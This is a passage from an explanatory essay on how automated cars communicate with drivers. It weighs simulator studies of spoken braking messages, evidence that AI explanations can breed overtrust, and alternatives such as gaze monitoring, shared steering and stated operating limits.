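At the higher speed, a warning about the obstacle would therefore come too late, however clear it was. The system could instead warn the driver about the cameras as soon as the glare began, perhaps a kilometre before the obstacle.

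Spoken explanations also take time. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 84 metres. "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds, during which the car travels 24 metres.

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested spoken messages about a car's automatic braking on 64 university students in a driving simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The students drove a 12-kilometre course, and the car braked by itself when a hazard such as a jaywalker suddenly appeared. One group heard "Car is braking", which the researchers called a "how" message. Another heard the "why" message, "Obstacle ahead". A third heard both in one sentence, and the fourth heard no message.

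Students who heard only "Car is braking" went over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only what the car was doing encouraged students to leave the driving to it. Among students who weren't told what the car was doing, hearing the reason made no difference to how they drove. Students who heard both drove most safely but had the most negative feelings about the drive, so a company that chose its messages by customer satisfaction could pick a less safe one.

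This is limited evidence that cars should explain every manoeuvre. The researchers compared six driving measures, including collisions and speeding, and only road-edge excursions differed significantly. If the messages had no effect and the measures were independent, at least one of the six would still show a result this strong about 6 percent of the time. The students were also steering for themselves, and the car braked for real hazards, so the experiment didn't test whether giving a reason helps someone notice that a system has failed.

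University of Michigan researchers later studied the timing of explanations by putting drivers in a simulator with a talking automated car, as Newman describes in *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, said in DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing* that explanations increased trust only if the car gave them before it acted. But more trust is an improvement only if it is justified. A driver should trust the car less when low sun impairs its cameras, for example.

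Some recent experiments use signals that drivers don't have to read or listen to. *Buzz Buzz* studies vibrations that inform drivers about road conditions while they are busy with something else. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) combines smells with sounds to remind drivers to take over from a Level 3 system. Such signals could suit a warning about the cameras, because the driver needs to know only that he must pay closer attention.

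### Explanations that make people too confident

Operators sometimes use explanations to reassure people. Upol Ehsan, a Georgia Institute of Technology researcher who studies how people interact with AI, once took a test ride in an Uber self-driving car. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) reports that Uber encouraged anxious passengers to watch a "pacifier" screen, which showed the car's view of the road with hazards in orange and red and safe areas in blue. Ehsan took the screen as an attempt to reassure him by explaining the car's behavior, but the alien-looking street scene made the ride feel stranger.

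Ehsan's experience shows that such a screen can fail to reassure people, but not that it makes them trust a car too much. A study of AI professionals, described in the same article, is better evidence of overtrust. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research and her colleagues gave 11 people at the company two popular tools that use charts to explain a model trained on American census data about incomes.

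The tools sometimes helped participants find missing data, but they more often led them to misread the model and trust it too much. Some participants couldn't say what the charts showed. They became more willing to deploy the model even when they felt something was wrong with it, and even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. A survey of about 200 other professionals found similar confusion.

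The participants were data scientists looking at charts, so the size of the effect may differ for motorists. But they had training and time to think, which drivers usually lack. A driver who sees a plausible reason for each of a hundred correct manoeuvres may conclude that the system understands the road, although none of those reasons explains how it performs in fog.

Ehsan still thinks that explanations in ordinary language can make people reflect on what a system is doing instead of agreeing with it. He and a colleague, Mark Riedl, trained a network to give reasons for its moves in the video game Frogger, such as "I'm moving left to stay behind the blue truck". It learned from recordings of people talking aloud as they played. This makes its reasons easy to understand, but they may describe how a person would have thought rather than what produced the move. In a car, a reason like this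 could make an unreliable system seem careful.

### When other measures do more

An explanation can't help a driver who isn't paying attention to it. In the Key Largo crash, the driver had bent down to look for his phone, and in Tempe the safety driver was watching a television show. A camera that tracked their gaze, with an alarm that sounded when they looked away for a second or two, would have helped either of them more than an explanation of each manoeuvre. According to NHTSA, Tesla concluded in a 2023 recall filing that Autopilot's controls may in some circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. NHTSA says this weakness can lead to foreseeable inattention and avoidable crashes.

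Monitoring is limited because a driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else, and even an attentive driver can't tell that a camera has lost its view. An alternative is to keep the driver physically involved. *Linking Behaviour and Perception* compares cars in which the driver steps in only when necessary with cars in which the driver and software share the steering and the driver continuously corrects the automation. Shared steering reduces the convenience that people buy these systems for.

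Stated limits work best for problems that a company can predict, such as low sun or roads the system wasn't designed for. A warning such as "Do not use when the sun is low ahead" lets a driver decide before there is any danger, which a message about an obstacle can't do. Training can teach the same limits, but few of the people Mason and colleagues surveyed opened even a short guide. If the software can recognise the conditions, it can prevent the driver from switching the system on, so the driver doesn't have to remember the rule.

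The driver needs an early warning of conditions that arise during a trip. *Buzz Buzz* cites research in which drivers took over better when they could do so at their own pace. A warning at the start of a fog bank makes that much easier than a warning when the car is already right behind a lorry. The car can also slow down as soon as its view gets worse, which gives the driver extra time even if he misses the warning.

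An explanation of a manoeuvre is most useful when it helps the driver predict the next one. The motorist whose car braked hard under a bridge could not have used an explanation during the braking. But if he had learned that evening, from a faithful explanation, that the software had mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, he would have known to watch the traffic behind him and be ready to override the brakes at the next bridge on a sunny day.
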